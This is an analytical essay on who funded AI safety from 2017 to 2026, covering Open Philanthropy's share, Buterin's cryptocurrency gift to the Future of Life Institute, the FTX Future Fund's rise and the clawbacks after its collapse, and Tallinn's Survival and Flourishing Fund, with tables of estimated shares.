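Open Philanthropy's large share of total giving is weak evidence that it had a near-monopoly on AI safety funding, or that a group it turned down would have had almost nowhere else to go. The evidence is especially weak because two grants, to OpenAI and Georgetown, made up $85m of the $100m in Open Philanthropy giving that can be traced for 2017–2019. Without them, Open Philanthropy gave $5m a year and other donors gave up to $6.7m, so its share was at least about 43%.

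The 43% is uncertain because the figure for other donors is only what remains of the $40m. If Open Philanthropy made another $10m of small AI grants in those three years, its share was 71% and other donors gave only $3.3m a year. Either way, it was the biggest funder of ordinary research groups, or close to it, but not the only one.

Some of it came from Tallinn. He began funding grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, in 2017 and moved this giving to SFF in 2019, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Small donors could also give through the Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017. MIRI had its own donors, including some who got rich when cryptocurrency prices rose in 2017.

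These sources were small, and not all of them stayed independent. McAleese estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund spent only about $10m on AI from its launch to 2023. In 2021 the fund outgrew its small donors and applied to larger institutions for money. Bergal, who wrote the fund's report on that year's grants, expected it to rely mainly on larger funders from then on, of which Open Philanthropy was one.

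Spending by universities and companies is harder to count. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates academic money from outside the effective altruism movement at about $1m in a normal year, and the whole academic contribution at $0.22m to $64m, depending on how much loosely related research is included. McAleese was fairly sure that effective altruist funders paid for most of the academic safety groups he listed, and gave CHAI as an example. For company safety teams, the nearest figure is Farquhar's forecast of $2.1m for 2017. Adding $1m for universities and $2.1m for companies to the spread-out count for 2019 lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 79% to 72%. Using $64m for universities instead of $1m would lower it to 26%.

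"Near-monopoly" is therefore too strong a term for the whole field. It is easier to defend for philanthropy alone, but by that standard Musk also had a near-monopoly in 2015, with 78% of gifts. Open Philanthropy was not much more dominant than Musk had been, but unlike him it kept giving.

New organisations' funding options depended on how much money they needed. A single researcher or a small team could try the Long-Term Future Fund or Tallinn. A new institution with dozens of staff had no obvious alternative to Open Philanthropy, which paid to launch both CHAI and CSET. CSET credits other supporters, including the Hewlett Foundation, but calls Open Philanthropy its main funder. Tallinn's grants to all causes in 2021, his highest annual total up to then, came to well under half of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Georgetown for CSET. "Dominance" therefore describes Open Philanthropy's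 position in funding large new nonprofits fairly well, although the evidence for this is the history of these two centres, not its share of AI safety philanthropy.

When Open Philanthropy explained its OpenAI grant, it said it was often hesitant to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable in OpenAI's case because OpenAI had other large sources of money, but it said this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". Later that year, it set out to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

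Open Philanthropy did little to bring in other donors. In his reviews for each year from 2017 to 2020, Karnofsky described outreach to them as a relatively low priority. The main exception came in November 2019, when Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, agreed to let Open Philanthropy allocate some of his giving. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky expected Delo to give about $5m a year at first, across all long-term causes. If Delo's first $5m had all gone to AI safety in 2020, Good Ventures would have provided 59% of the field's philanthropic funding that year, compared with the 76% that Open Philanthropy allocated.

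## The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

The 2021 totals for Open Philanthropy and Tallinn leave out three cryptocurrency gifts with a combined headline value of about $685m, nearly twelve times what Open Philanthropy is known to have awarded that year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tokens worth about $665m and gave MIRI $4m. An anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI another $15.6m. These amounts come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which also puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving up to the end of 2024 at $336m, about half the headline value of Buterin's gift to FLI.

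Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether, Ethereum's own currency. The gift was worth about $3.8m at the price implied by Fortune (2021) for another of his ether gifts that week. Ether trades in large volumes, so this gift is much easier to value than the tokens he gave FLI. Together, the two MIRI gifts were about two and a half times as large as Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI.

### From tokens to cash

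The tokens were Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency that someone using the name Ryoshi had launched in August 2020. Ryoshi sent half the coins to Buterin without asking, and told buyers the currency would grow as long as Buterin did not sell. By May 2021 Buterin's coins were worth more than $1bn on paper. He sold some, then split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis.

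The headline value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. That price may come from a small trade, and a large sale pushes it down. Fortune reported that the CryptoRelief gift alone, about 10% of the available coins, cut the price by 33%. The gift's value therefore fell from about $1.1bn to $0.76bn, possibly before CryptoRelief had sold any of it.

A large holding of tokens can sell for far less than its headline value. Suppose an automated exchange holds $20m of a token and $20m of ether, amounts chosen only for illustration, and sets its price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Someone then sells it tokens with a headline value of $665m, about 33 times as many as it holds. The exchange now has 34.25 times its original number of tokens, so it must keep 1/34.25 of its ether. The seller gets the rest, worth $19.4m, or about 3% of the headline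 value.

Buterin had similarly expected FLI to cash out $10–25m, according to CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026), but by his account it raised roughly $500m. He did not explain how. A seller can raise more than in the example above by selling in small lots and waiting for new buyers.

FLI's tax filings broadly support Buterin's figure. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows donations of $670.5m in 2021, up from $0.48m in 2020, and a loss of $123.6m on assets FLI sold during the year. FLI ended 2021 with net assets of $537.1m and lost another $150.8m on its investments in 2022. Its accounts don't break down the 2022 loss, so it is unclear how much came from Shiba Inu.

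The two years' losses total $274m. That leaves FLI with about $391m to spend or give away, or 59% of the headline $665m. This is still more than the $336m McAleese counts for Open Philanthropy.

### Buterin's share in 2021

The table below adds the two MIRI gifts to the earlier 2021 estimate of $86.6m, which counts Open Philanthropy's awards in full. It then shows four ways of counting the FLI gift. The second row differs from the first only in using the gift's value after losses.

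| How the FLI gift counts | Buterin ($m) | All donors ($m) | Buterin's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full, at headline value | 669.0 | 771.2 | 87% | 8% |
| In full, after two years' losses | 395.0 | 497.2 | 79% | 12% |
| Only what FLI spent in 2021 | 20.1 | 122.3 | 16% | 47% |
| Left out | 4.0 | 106.2 | 4% | 55% |

If the whole gift is counted in 2021, Buterin replaces Good Ventures as the field's largest donor, and the choice of valuation makes little difference. At the gift's headline value, the two largest donors account for 94% of the total, and the Herfindahl index is 0.76, equivalent to 1.3 donors of equal size.

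The first two rows overstate Buterin's AI safety funding by counting the whole gift. FLI also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and he said it had shown him a plan covering all the major risks. Counting half of the headline value as AI safety lowers his share to 77%. He stays ahead of Open Philanthropy if at least 9% of the gift counts.

In the last two rows, Open Philanthropy is the largest donor and Tallinn is second. McAleese's chart is close to the last row. It omits the $665m but includes $25m for FLI under "Other", which McAleese describes as a cryptocurrency donation without naming the donor. Adding $25m to the last row lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 44%. If the money was Buterin's, he replaces Tallinn as the second-largest donor.

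### Where the money went

FLI gave away nearly all its remaining assets in 2022, mostly to organisations that would hold the money or grant it to others. The next table combines ProPublica's total for 2021 with FLI's accounts for 2022, its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Total spending ($m) | Grants ($m) | Own programmes and administration ($m) | Known grants to related bodies ($m) |
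|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.1 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 187.6 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 | – |

The last column relies on Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, which copies grants from FLI's tax filings. It lists $162.6m to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0m to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but they appear to be from 2022, because its latest FLI filing is for 2024 and 2022 is the only year through 2024 when FLI made grants that large. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 filing, which Siviq reproduces, shows revenue of $163.3m, so nearly all its starting money came from FLI.

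Those two grants account for half of what FLI gave away in 2022. About $159m of the rest has no named recipient, even counting every grant in Kindora's list that could date from 2022. Some of it may have gone abroad. Siviq's copy of FLI's filing for 2024 lists American recipients by name but breaks down foreign grants only by region.

The Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, now serves as FLI's endowment. It is led by Max Tegmark, FLI's president. According to Kindora, the foundation's assets grew from $147.7m to $174.4m over two years, apparently to the end of 2024. It granted $46m in that period, so investment gains or new gifts must have more than covered the grants. It gave FLI $45.2m in 2025, a rate that would use up $174.4m in less than four years without further gains.

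FLI received $70.5m from the Lightcone Foundation in 2023–2025, 99% of the donations it reported for those years. This money is mostly, perhaps entirely, Buterin's 2021 gift returning to FLI, so treating it as new philanthropy would count the gift twice. Manifund's Trace database draws on both organisations' tax filings and FLI's own grant list, so anyone using it to calculate Buterin's share has to remove the transfers between them in both directions.

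FLI's grants to outside groups have been modest by comparison. In 2024 it gave $1.5m to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk. Another $365,000 supported collaboration with CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped launch. But FLI also gave $619,861 that year for research on nuclear war and $169,000 for conserving biodiversity. Kindora also lists a grant of $161,865 to Good Ventures for a fellowship programme in machine learning.

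FLI also runs fellowships, including one named after Buterin for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who work on existential risks from AI. The fellowships seem to be a small part of its spending. It gave $125,000 directly to individuals in the United States in 2024, though some fellowship money may go through universities.

FLI's spending on its own campaigns has grown faster. It spent $1.0m on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9m in 2024 and $5.8m in 2025. The 2024 filing lists $1.1m for a communications firm and $0.28m in lobbying fees, alongside $1.5m for research on securing computing hardware. A count of grants alone would omit all of this spending, even though other donors fund nonprofits to do the same kind of policy and technical work.

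Grants also grew in 2025, to $26.7m. The eight publicly known grants total $7.08m, about a quarter of that amount.

### When to count an endowment

McAleese had good reason to leave the $665m out of a yearly chart. The chart is meant to show what funding is available, but most of this money was not available to grantees in 2021, and its headline value is a poor measure of what anyone could spend. Counting it all that year would make Open Philanthropy's share fall to 8% and then recover, even though the groups that depended on Open Philanthropy still needed it just as much.

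Leaving Buterin's gift out permanently is harder to defend. McAleese's table for 2024 lists $5.0m for FLI, but FLI spent $17.4m. Using the larger figure lowers Open Philanthropy's share of that year's philanthropic funding from 72% to 63% and makes Buterin the second-largest donor, with 17%. That 17% is an upper limit, because some of the $17.4m went to causes other than AI. Buterin falls to third if SFF's AI grants came to $35m, as they probably did.

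The omission of FLI matters more for 2025. Manifund's summary table of funders has no row for FLI, and the amounts it lists for that year add up to $566m. FLI's total spending of $46.2m would put it third, behind Coefficient Giving and Longview and ahead of SFF, at $35m. FLI's grants alone would rank fifth. Adding its total spending to the table lowers Coefficient's share from 72% to 67%.

Counting what FLI spends each year is the best rule for a yearly share, mainly because compilers already treat Good Ventures that way. They count Moskovitz and Tuna's money when the foundation grants it to AI safety, not when the foundation receives it. Counting Buterin's gift when FLI received it, but Good Ventures' money only when it is granted, would exaggerate his share in 2021 and hide it in every later year. The cases differ because Good Ventures can spend its money on malaria instead, while Buterin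 can't take his gift back. But FLI can also choose causes other than AI.

The spending rule requires removing transfers between FLI and its related bodies, which is impossible for 2022 while so many recipients are unknown. It also leaves out the money still in reserve, so a yearly series should list the endowment separately, as assets rather than giving.

That reserve makes FLI much less dependent on the field's usual funders. Open Philanthropy gave it $176,000 in 2020, equal to more than a third of its donations that year. Since 2021, FLI has been able to pay for work that Good Ventures would not support. It is less independent of Tallinn, who sits on its five-member board and has a say in how it spends the endowment. In the top-two share, Tallinn's giving and Buterin's endowment are nonetheless counted as separate sources.

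The Future of Life Institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In March 2026 he publicly criticised its turn towards cultural and political action, and said he had raised his concerns privately several times. He had already handed over the money, so he could not respond by ending his funding, as Good Ventures could.

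## The FTX Future Fund's entry and collapse, 2022

The next large donor from cryptocurrency was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX and was worth about $24bn in mid-2022 by Forbes's estimate. He supplied most of the FTX Foundation's money, and three colleagues also contributed. In late February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its areas of interest included AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a small team that included the philosopher Will MacAskill.

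At its launch, the fund said it planned to give at least $100m in 2022 and could in principle manage $1bn. The newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* suggested that $100m would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy. That comparison only works for "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect humanity's long-term future. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650m in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

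### What the fund awarded

The fund wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. It held a three-week open call, received over 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. It also gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The regrantors proposed grants, which staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Staff found the remaining projects themselves.

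FTX Future Fund (2022) published totals for each method in June. The amounts are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Method | Awards | Total ($m) | AI awards | AI total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

Only 15% of the money went to AI. More than half of that came through regrantors, including $5m for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Through its open call, the fund gave $1.5m to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on the theory of AI alignment. Smaller awards paid for a summer course in machine learning safety and for prizes at computer vision and machine learning conferences.

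The AI label leaves out some relevant grants. Staff gave $2m to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. They must have filed that grant under another heading, since the only award they labelled AI was for $5m.

### Figures that are easy to confuse

Four totals for Bankman-Fried's giving are in circulation, and they measure different things.

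- **$132m** is what the Future Fund had awarded to all causes by June. It includes investments, such as $10m in a company developing a Covid vaccine.
- **$160m** is what the whole FTX Foundation had given to all causes by September, according to a Forbes figure that Sempere quoted.
- **$20m** is the AI part of the June total.
- **$32m** is McAleese's estimate of the fund's AI safety grants from February to August, from its grants database. He also gives the $20m, for February to June.

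Sempere guessed that 50–80% of the $160m, or $80–128m, went to longtermist causes. That looks slightly low, because the Future Fund's awards by June came to 83% of that total. But some of those awards were investments, and the fund had probably not paid all of them by then.

The two AI figures are easier to reconcile. McAleese counted grants up to August 1, about six weeks after the June update. At its earlier pace, the fund would have awarded about $9m more to AI in that time, which explains most of the $12m difference.

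Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees also led a $580m funding round for Anthropic. That was an investment, so it does not count as philanthropy.

### The collapse and the unpaid grants

The fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and doubted the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants. They expected the fund would be unable to honour many of its commitments.

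Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects, provides the best indication of how much went unpaid. By June the fund had awarded about $14m to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15m to Longview Philanthropy and $5m to the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high school students. Effective Ventures received $26.8m from FTX and its foundation in all of 2022. If all three awards went through Effective Ventures, FTX paid at most 79% of them. The proportion could easily be lower for other grantees. The American charity's eventual settlement included $2.5m related to Atlas, half of what the fund had awarded the programme.

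### The clawbacks

Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover certain payments made before the company filed for bankruptcy. Section 547 of the bankruptcy code covers payments to existing creditors in the 90 days before filing, and Section 548 covers "fraudulent transfers" in the two years before. A transfer can count as fraudulent if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. Charities normally give donors nothing of financial value, so good faith gives them little protection.

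McAleese excluded grants made after August 1 because many of them would have to be returned. His cutoff roughly matches the 90-day rule, but earlier grants were also at risk because the Future Fund existed for less than nine months, which put every grant it made within the two-year window.

Effective Ventures repaid the most. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of the money was FTX's own, and the rest came from other donors who had agreed to its use for the repayment. Most of the repayment related to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $750,000 related to the Long-Term Future Fund.

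The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5m from FTX. In October 2023 the estate's managers told the bankruptcy court that they wanted information about this money, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

The FTX estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone in May 2024. Lightcone was then legally part of the Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the suit as a section 548 claim. A press account copied by Longterm Wiki puts the disputed grants at $4.9m, made up of $2m in March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9m. The estate also wanted back a $1m deposit on a Berkeley hotel, which it described as an unpaid loan.

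Lightcone says it received about $4m in grants from FTX and had spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. It offered to return more than it had left, and says the estate refused without making a counter-offer. In July 2024 the defence asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

Most other grantees had much smaller sums at stake. According to court papers cited by a commenter on *habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread about the Effective Ventures settlement, suing many of the smaller organisations and people funded through Effective Ventures would cost more than it was worth. They might also have had better legal defences than the charity that passed on the money. The cost of suing probably protected most individual grantees too. Of the 262 awards the Future Fund had made by June, 119 were for less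 than $50,000 and totalled only $2m. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more totalled $109m, so the estate could pursue most of the money by approaching a few dozen recipients.

By 2026 the risk to grantees had mostly passed. The bankruptcy code generally gives an estate two years from the filing to start suits of this kind, so FTX's deadline was November 2024. A grantee that had not been sued by then, and had not agreed to extend the deadline, is probably safe. FTX's recovery trust was still pursuing other kinds of suits after that. In December 2025 it dropped a $50m suit against AZA Finance, an African financial technology company, over an alleged scheme to defraud FTX, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm* (2025).

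### Good Ventures' share in 2022

Calculating Good Ventures' share requires an estimate of its AI giving in 2022. McAleese counts $336m of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy up to the end of 2024, including $46m in 2023 and $63.6m in 2024. That leaves $226m for the years before 2023. The awards traced above for 2015 to 2021 add up to $173m, so about $53m remains for 2022. Some of that must be small grants from before 2022, so the table below uses $50m.

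Other donors' giving is harder to estimate. The table's estimate of $20m for 2022 consists of $10m from SFF, $6.3m that FLI spent on its own programmes and administration, and $3.7m from the Long-Term Future Fund and small donors. The SFF figure is based on McAleese's totals, which imply that SFF gave AI safety no more than $23m from 2019 to 2022. The estimate excludes FLI's $373m of grants in 2022, most of which went to related bodies or unnamed recipients.

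| How the Future Fund counts | Future Fund ($m) | All donors ($m) | Good Ventures' share | Future Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 70 | 71% | – |
| Awards up to August 1 | 32 | 102 | 49% | 31% |
| Awards up to the collapse, at the same pace | 53 | 123 | 41% | 43% |
| Money paid | 25 | 95 | 53% | 26% |
| Money paid, less half returned | 12.5 | 82.5 | 61% | 15% |

The Future Fund's awards up to August lowered Good Ventures' share by 22 percentage points. If the fund kept up that pace until November, it awarded slightly more to AI safety than Good Ventures did, and Bankman-Fried was briefly the field's largest donor. This is the least certain row, because it assumes the fund's pace stayed constant. The fund was still making grants in October, when it awarded Lightcone another $1.5m, according to Longterm Wiki.

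The "money paid" row is based on FTX having paid 79% of the $32m, the highest proportion consistent with the Effective Ventures figures. If FTX paid only half, as it may have done for Atlas, Good Ventures' share would be 58% rather than 53%.

How much of the AI money went back is unclear. The Effective Ventures settlement accounts for very little of it, because most of the grants it covered were for other causes. About two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants go to AI, so about $0.5m of its $750,000 counts as AI money. The Lightcone case doesn't affect these figures if the Future Fund filed all of Lightcone's grants under other causes. Three awards, including those to Ought and Levine, made up $11.5m of the $20m awarded to AI by June. Each was large enough to be worth pursuing, so the last row assumes that half was returned. If every grantee had repaid in full, as Effective Ventures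 did, Good Ventures' share would be back at 71%.

These shares depend heavily on the $50m figure for Good Ventures, but the size of the fall depends on it much less. If the figure is $30m instead, the Future Fund's awards up to August lower Good Ventures' share from 60% to 37%. If it is $100m, they lower the share from 83% to 66%. Across this range, the fall is about 18 to 23 points.

The dilution lasted about eight and a half months, from the Future Fund's launch to its team's resignations. In 2023, grantees could still spend money they had already received, but some set it aside in case they had to return it. The fund made no grants that year, though SFF's AI safety giving grew to about $30m, nearly what the Future Fund had awarded by August 2022.

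### Emergency funding after the collapse

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because the stock market fell, according to Berger. Karnofsky announced in November that it would honour existing commitments but pause most new longtermist grants while it worked out how much stricter to be about funding. With the FTX Foundation gone, many more groups would be competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so it would have to fund a smaller fraction of them.

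The pause lasted about seven weeks, until around the end of December. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and sorted them into tiers by value for money. They then considered the cost of funding everything down to each tier and chose a level they could sustain, based partly on how long the money would last. With investment returns of 5% a year, the money lasts about 20 years if 8% of the initial capital is spent each year, and about 50 years if 5.5% is spent.

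Open Philanthropy published the result in January 2023. Grants worth 40% of the money it had given over those 18 months would clearly pass the new bar, and another 30% would pass under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the money would pass. He still expected longtermist funding to stay flat or grow. On a flat budget, the new bar would free almost half of the money for projects that Open Philanthropy had not been funding, including some that had lost their FTX funding.

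Open Philanthropy also invited applications from those grantees if FTX had never paid them or if they wanted to return what they had received. It promised to consider the value of stability but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. It declined to insure grantees against clawbacks. One commenter thought insurance could backfire, because people are more willing to sue someone who can pay.

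Open Philanthropy gave individuals $753,162 to help them change careers. That is more than a third of the $2m that the Future Fund had awarded in grants under $50,000 by June, though the two groups of recipients may not overlap much. Support for organisations is harder to add up, because Open Philanthropy lists it among its ordinary grants.

People disagreed about how generous the rescue should be. One commenter on Karnofsky's announcement argued that Open Philanthropy should raise its spending for a year, because the stranded projects had already started and been vetted by people it trusted, so the extra money would be unusually effective. Another replied that FTX had made grants easier to get and that some of its grantees would not have met a normal standard. This commenter thought it better to give weak projects three months of funding to wind down than to fund them for years. Sempere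 doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to evaluate another $100m of grants a year.

Other donors did less. Open Philanthropy let people who could give six figures or more contribute to its rescue effort or take over particular applications. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered bridging grants of less than $10,000, funded by its staff and a few other donors. It later closed applications and referred people to Open Philanthropy and SFF. Tallinn was the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a new grantmaker that planned to give away $5m in its first round, but it was open to longtermist projects in general.

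There is little evidence about which organisations closed or shrank, and Lightcone is the clearest case. It ran out of money in early 2023, after paying for building work, and stayed in deficit until about the third quarter. It asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing bills. The Alignment Research Center also disclosed that it had received money from FTX, but there is no sign that it had to shrink.

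A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, but the data leave out the Future Fund, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of its collapse. Another commenter listed organisations that had shrunk by 2025, including CSER, but did not blame FTX. FHI had closed, though lack of money was not the stated reason.

### Did the fund make the field safer?

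People were already worried about relying on a few rich donors before the collapse. In a March 2022 essay, summarised by Longterm Wiki, Rhys Lindmark welcomed FTX's money but also raised the danger of depending on it. The Future Fund may have reduced the reliance on a few donors or added a second point of failure, depending partly on whether one looks at who chose the grants or who paid for them.

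With the FTX Future Fund, a project that Open Philanthropy had turned down could approach dozens of regrantors. The fund thought it would have missed most of their grants without them. But over half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. Staff, led by a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, allocated more than half of the money, and they expected that other funders would have paid for most of their best grants anyway.

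The supply of money changed less. Counting awards up to August, Good Ventures' share fell from 71% to 49%, but the top two donors' combined share fell only from 86% to 80%, because Bankman-Fried replaced Tallinn as the second-largest donor. The Herfindahl index fell from 0.54 to 0.35, equivalent to going from 1.9 to 2.8 equal-sized donors, which would have been a real improvement if it had lasted.

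The FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy were both in trouble in 2022, when each most needed the other as a second donor. Open Philanthropy's assets had dropped by almost half by the time FTX's grantees sought help. The causes were different, since fraud brought down FTX, but both fortunes depended on volatile technology or cryptocurrency holdings.

The fund was extra money for people who received small grants and kept them, but it gave organisations with large grants a second funder whose failure could harm them. In one respect it was a riskier funder than Good Ventures. A group that Good Ventures stops funding keeps what it has already received, whereas FTX's grantees could lose their future funding and also owe money they had spent. Getting paid in advance, the usual protection against an unreliable donor, would not have helped them.

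## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype, became the second-largest donor to AI safety again after FTX collapsed. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts his fortune at about $900m and Moskovitz's at over $12bn, at least thirteen times as much.

Tallinn's giving before 2019 is hard to add up. He gave to CSER and MIRI, and in January 2018 he gave 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, to Faculty AI, a London company in which he had invested, according to company filings cited by Fortune (2020). The Faculty AI gift was for work on problems with current AI, such as bias and privacy, so it would not count as AI safety under McAleese's definition. From 2017 he also gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which used about $2m of his money to start SFF in 2019.

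In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn publicly committed to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price of the year, each year from 2020 to 2024. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so he owed $14.4m, and he reported giving $22m. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed $42m, and he gave $51m. The $22m and $51m count only grants to final recipients.

The pledge formula used the year's lowest price, so a brief peak could not raise what he owed. The minimum still nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 without any new decision by Tallinn, and a long slump would have let him cut back just as sharply. But he gave more than the formula required, and SFF's grants fell by only 7% in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices crashed. The pledge has now ended. Tallinn promised at least $10m for SFF's 2025 round, which recommended granting $34.33m of his money.

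### How the S-process chooses grants

SFF makes most of its grants through the "S-process", short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained it roughly as follows:

1. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. Each one states how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant.
2. The donor states how much they value letting each recommender hand out successive dollars.
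3. Software takes turns between the recommenders. On each turn, it gives some money to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
4. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which applications to discuss further, and change their numbers. The software then recalculates the grants.
5. After the last meeting, the donor can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose recommenders A and B have $400,000 to distribute in steps of $100,000, and no applicant can use more than $200,000. The table shows how much good they think each dollar would do, on an arbitrary scale.

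| Applicant | A, first $100,000 | A, second $100,000 | B, first $100,000 | B, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Think tank | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Training course | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

A goes first and funds the lab (10), then B funds the course (9). On the second turn, A prefers giving the lab another $100,000 (6) to giving the think tank its first $100,000 (5), so A funds the lab again. B also funds the course again (5) rather than the think tank (4). The lab and the course end up with $200,000 each, and the think tank gets nothing.

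Averaging the two sets of numbers would give a different result. The lab's first $100,000 would score 6, the think tank's and the course's 4.5 each, and the lab's second 3.5. The think tank would then get $100,000 at the expense of the course. The think tank would also get $100,000 if the donor trusted A more and gave A three of the four turns.

By design, the S-process favours projects that one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them quite like. Since 2024, SFF has tempered this by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that uses the average of the recommenders' numbers.

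Tallinn started Speculation Grants, a faster type of SFF award, in January 2022 by giving individuals money to distribute as they saw fit. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) announced that he had $200,000 to give away. About 40 people now have budgets of $400,000–500,000 each, according to Manifund, and an applicant who wins one of their grants is guaranteed a place in the next round. SFF deducts any Speculation Grant from the applicant's final recommendation.

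Like the Future Fund's regrantors, these people gave applicants many more decision-makers to try, but nearly all of the money came from Tallinn.

### SFF's yearly totals

The table adds up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and in the fund's later announcements. The last column comes from its grant list.

| Year | SFF total, all causes ($m) | Paid by named donors other than Tallinn ($m) |
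|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32.7 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 0 |
| 2026 (Main Round only) | 63.6 | 29.0 |

These totals add up to about $218m, close to the $216m that SFF reports for its whole history. Part of the difference may come from the last quarter of 2019, for which SFF announced $2.01m but lists grants worth only $0.92m.

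SFF's announcements for 2023 add up to $42.3m, but its homepage shows $33m. The difference is $9.62m from Lightspeed Grants, which SFF included in its announcement at Tallinn's request but seems to have left out of the homepage chart.

McAleese's figure of $19.9m for 2024 covers only SFF's main round. The $41m on SFF's homepage also includes $4.1m from a round on "flexHEGs", hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips, and $16.6m from SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses grants without taking applications. The committee's largest grant was $4m for safety work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

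Most of the money McAleese omitted went to AI. Adding the flexHEG round and all of the committee's grants except those to the Signal Foundation, Our World in Data and Rootclaim raises SFF's AI giving for 2024 from $13.2m to about $32m. That would put Open Philanthropy's share of that year's philanthropic funding at 59%, close to the earlier estimate of 58%, which used a different method.

According to the forum tally mentioned earlier, 86% of SFF's money went to AI in 2025. The person who made the tally sorted 89 organisations by cause after looking at their websites. Counting only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI lowers the share to 82%, and counting every organisation that does some AI work raises it to 89%.

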